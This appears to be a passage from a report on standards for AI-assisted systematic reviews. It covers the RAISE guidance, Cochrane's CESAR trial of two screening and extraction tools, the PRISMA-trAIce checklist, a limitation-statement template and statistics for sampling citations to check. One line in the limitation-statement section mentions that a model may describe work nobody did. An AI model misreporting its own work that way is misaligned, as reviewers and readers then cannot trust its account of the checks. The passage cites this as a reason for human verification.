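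Thomas and Hair explain the last two rows by saying that "summarisation is not synthesis". Reviewers who combine studies have to decide whether the studies are similar enough to combine and test whether the result holds under different assumptions, and a model that condenses text does neither. A deep research agent that delivers a finished review is doing the tasks in those rows, so an author following RAISE could use its report to get oriented but not as the review itself.

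The guidance is less clear about drafting. Thomas and Hair list it among the uses that need human verification. Nested Knowledge puts general text generation in a stricter category, where the output serves as ideas and starting points that people then rewrite extensively. Using a model to draft a paragraph is probably safer when people have already reached the conclusions it will present.

Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* currently recommends that teams "proceed with mitigations", meaning verification or validation, for every tool based on a language model. Flemyng suggests rejecting a tool if, for example, the only evidence for its performance comes from its developer. But researchers have not agreed on how accurate a tool must be, so two teams could follow RAISE carefully and still accept very different error rates.

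### Cochrane's study of two tools

Cochrane is running a study called CESAR to test how well such tools work in real reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which is borrowed from drug trials that compare several treatments with one control group and drop the treatments that do badly. The control in CESAR is the usual process, in which two trained people independently complete each step.

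Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 tools that developers submitted, and Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes the plan for testing them. Teams updating 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews will use the tools to screen abstracts and full papers and to extract data, both with human help and fully automatically. The researchers will record errors, the time needed to reach a verified result, and whether the errors change a meta-analysis or a certainty rating. They will also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the answers stay the same.

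Each tool has to meet two standards to stay in the study. In screening, a tool fails if it finds fewer than 80% of the eligible studies, or if the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The second standard is lenient in small samples. A tool that missed 5 of 50 eligible studies could continue, because its confidence interval would still extend above 95%.

The published standards for data extraction set different pairs of limits for the share of data items found. Flemyng gives 92% and 97%, while Gartlehner gives 90% and 98%. Both call for stopping a tool if more than 3% of its items contain major errors, meaning errors that could lead to a wrong conclusion.

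The second limit on major errors looks like a mistake. Both versions stop a tool if the upper end of its confidence interval exceeds 2% or 2.5%. The upper end is the pessimistic estimate of the error rate, so even a tool that made no major errors in its first 100 items would fail, with an upper limit of about 3.6%. The researchers presumably mean the lower end, since Gartlehner explains the rule as a test of the most optimistic estimate.

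The study also has a conflict of interest, which Gartlehner discloses. RTI International, where Gartlehner works, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024, though Gartlehner has no personal interest in either tool. Nested Knowledge had the highest score for alignment with RAISE (8 out of 10), so its selection is not surprising. Laser AI scored 6, lower than four tools that Cochrane did not select, but Cochrane also considered other criteria, such as technical fit with its software.

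In September 2026 Cochrane still expected the findings later in the year, and none seem to have appeared so far. They will cover screening and data extraction. The study does not test writing, so the findings won't show whether a model can write a sound synthesis or an honest limitation statement.

### Checklists for AI-assisted reviews

PRISMA 2020 already asks authors to report automation tools, but its authors wrote it before language models were in common use. Holst (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposes a longer checklist called PRISMA-trAIce. (The text gives the number of items as 14, but the table lists 17.)

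Its most useful item covers human oversight. Authors report how many people checked the AI's output, whether they worked independently, what proportion they checked and how they settled disagreements. Writing "A human reviewed all outputs" would not be enough. Under another item, authors provide a flow diagram that separates the studies a model excluded from those people excluded. None of the items requires authors to report where an individual number came from.

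PRISMA-trAIce is not an official PRISMA checklist. Moher (2026), writing for the PRISMA Executive in *PRISMA-trAIce*, explains that the checklist's developers did not follow the required process and gave very little information about how they chose the items. Holst acknowledges that the checklist had no formal consensus process or user study, but argues that several years of consultation would produce a guideline for obsolete technology. Both points are fair, and authors can report everything on the list without calling it a PRISMA standard. Moher expects official guidance "soon", as a partial update of PRISMA 2020.

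PRISMA-AI and MEDAI-LLM-SUMM have similar names to these guidelines but serve different purposes. PRISMA-AI, which is still in development, is for reviews *about* AI interventions, according to PRISMA's list of extensions. MEDAI-LLM-SUMM is for studies that evaluate medical summarizers. A team that used a model to help review blood-pressure drugs would not need either one.

Since October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv has taken review articles only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. This should keep out many hastily generated reviews, but journals also publish papers with invented references, so acceptance does not guarantee that the citations are sound.

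### A limitation section for an AI-written review

Cochrane's disclosure template covers the tool, its purpose, the human oversight and the tool's known limitations. Readers of an AI-written review also need to know what went wrong in that review. The template below includes both.

| Line to complete | Fault it exposes | Fault it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| "We searched [sources] on [date] using [terms]. We could not open [websites or papers]." | A search that missed a subscription journal or a blocked website | How many relevant studies the search terms failed to match |
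| "We read [number] studies in full and only the abstracts of [names]." | A conclusion that depends on an abstract | A full paper that the model misread |
| "We excluded [number] studies, listed with reasons in [place]." | A wrong or selective exclusion | Results that nobody published |
| "[Model or person] judged risk of bias using [tool]. [Person] checked [number] of [total] judgments." | Missing or unchecked appraisals | A wrong rating that the checker accepted |
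| "We could not trace these numbers to a table or passage: [list]." | Unverifiable statistics | A traceable number from the wrong group |
| "[Model and version] did [tasks] on [date]." | Use of an outdated model, or one with known weaknesses | Any particular error |
| "[Person] checked all [number] figures behind the conclusions and [number] random citations, and found [number] errors." | Little or no human checking | Errors outside the sample, or ones the checker missed |

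Software should fill in the first two lines from its search log, and a named person should complete the last one, because a model may describe work that nobody did.

An empty list of untraced numbers could mean that every number has a source or that nobody looked. Authors should write either "none, after checking all of them" or "not checked".

Each line should also name the result it affects, so that readers know which figure to look up. For the Swedish mammography trial, a review might state: "We read this trial as an abstract and took the group sizes from a news summary, so our count of interval cancers is approximate."

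### How many citations should a person check?

A March 2026 guide advises checking 10–15% of the citations in an AI-written synthesis and distrusting the synthesis if fewer than 90% of those are accurate, but a small sample can easily miss a serious problem.

Let p be the true share of bad citations. If a person checks n citations at random, the chance that all of them are good is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

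upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 20 citations are checked and none has an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 13.9%. A review in which one citation in seven is bad would still pass such a check about 5% of the time.

| Citations checked, no errors found | True error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The number of citations checked matters much more than the percentage. In a review with 100 citations, the guide's advice means checking 10 to 15, and in a review with 40 it means checking only 4 to 6. (The formula assumes a very long reference list. For 15 clean citations out of exactly 100, the limit is 16% instead of 18%.)

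The 90% rule can also pass syntheses that should fail and fail ones that should pass. With 15 citations, one error gives 93% accuracy and two give 87%, so a synthesis fails if the checker finds at least two errors. A synthesis with 20% bad citations would pass 17% of the time, and one with only 5% would fail 17% of the time. With 10 citations, a synthesis with 20% bad citations would pass 38% of the time.

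These figures hold only if the checker recognizes every bad citation. If the checker notices only two thirds of them, the upper limit after 20 apparently correct citations rises from 14% to 21%. The checker therefore has to compare the number, group and time point with the cited passage. A sample of citations also leaves out claims without citations, so it is better to sample random sentences and count a missing citation as a failure.

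#### Check every number behind the conclusion

A random check gives every error the same weight, although some matter more than others. A wrong median age in a description of the Swedish trial would probably do no harm, but a wrong confidence interval could make a nonsignificant result look like proof that AI support prevents interval cancers.

Checking a random sample of citations is also unlikely to find an error that affects the review's conclusion. Suppose a review has 200 citations and its conclusion depends on five of them. A random sample of 20 has a 59% chance of including none of the five. If only one of the five is wrong, the sample has a 10% chance of including it.

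A person should therefore check all five important numbers and then a random sample of the others, which gives a rough idea of how reliable the rest of the text is. To find the important numbers, the checker can ask whether an error in each one would change the conclusion.

### Do these rules make reviews better?

Disclosure does not correct errors. If the retracted *PNAS* commentary had disclosed that Copilot formatted its references, the references would still have been false. Disclosure also does not guarantee careful work. The 188 published reviews that disclosed automation had weaknesses, and they reported too little about their prompts and human checks. Disclosure is still useful because it helps readers decide what to check and helps researchers find the reviews they need to study.

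Another objection is that checking uses up the time AI saves. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on AI search tools, concludes that writing prompts and verifying output can offset the time saved. Nested Knowledge cites an independent evaluation in which its software saved about 85% of the time and found at least 90% of what it should have. That saving is hard to interpret unless it accounts for the hours people spent finding and fixing what the software missed, so the right measure is the one CESAR uses, the time to a verified result.

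At five minutes per citation, checking all 200 in the example takes nearly 17 hours, while checking the five important ones and 20 others takes about two. Two hours seems reasonable for a review that could influence treatment. Checking all of them may still be worthwhile for data extraction, where every number feeds into the meta-analysis.

Human checks are imperfect too. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research showing that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor. A tool with a similar error rate could therefore be acceptable if its errors were no more serious and people could catch them as easily. The paper also describes a 2022 survey in which 89% of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines had used an automation tool. Respondents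 often stopped using tools, mainly because they didn't know enough about how well the tools worked. Better public evaluations, which RAISE asks developers to provide, would address that problem.

The evidence that any of the rules improves reviews is very thin. CESAR tests tools, and the comparison Jay and colleagues plan to publish in 2027 is between AI-assisted and traditional reviews. Neither compares authors who follow RAISE with authors who don't. Cochrane's disclosure rule allows a similar comparison because it took effect on different dates for different types of review. Researchers could check the numbers in reviews submitted before and after each date against the original studies, although they would have to allow for improvements in the models over the same months.
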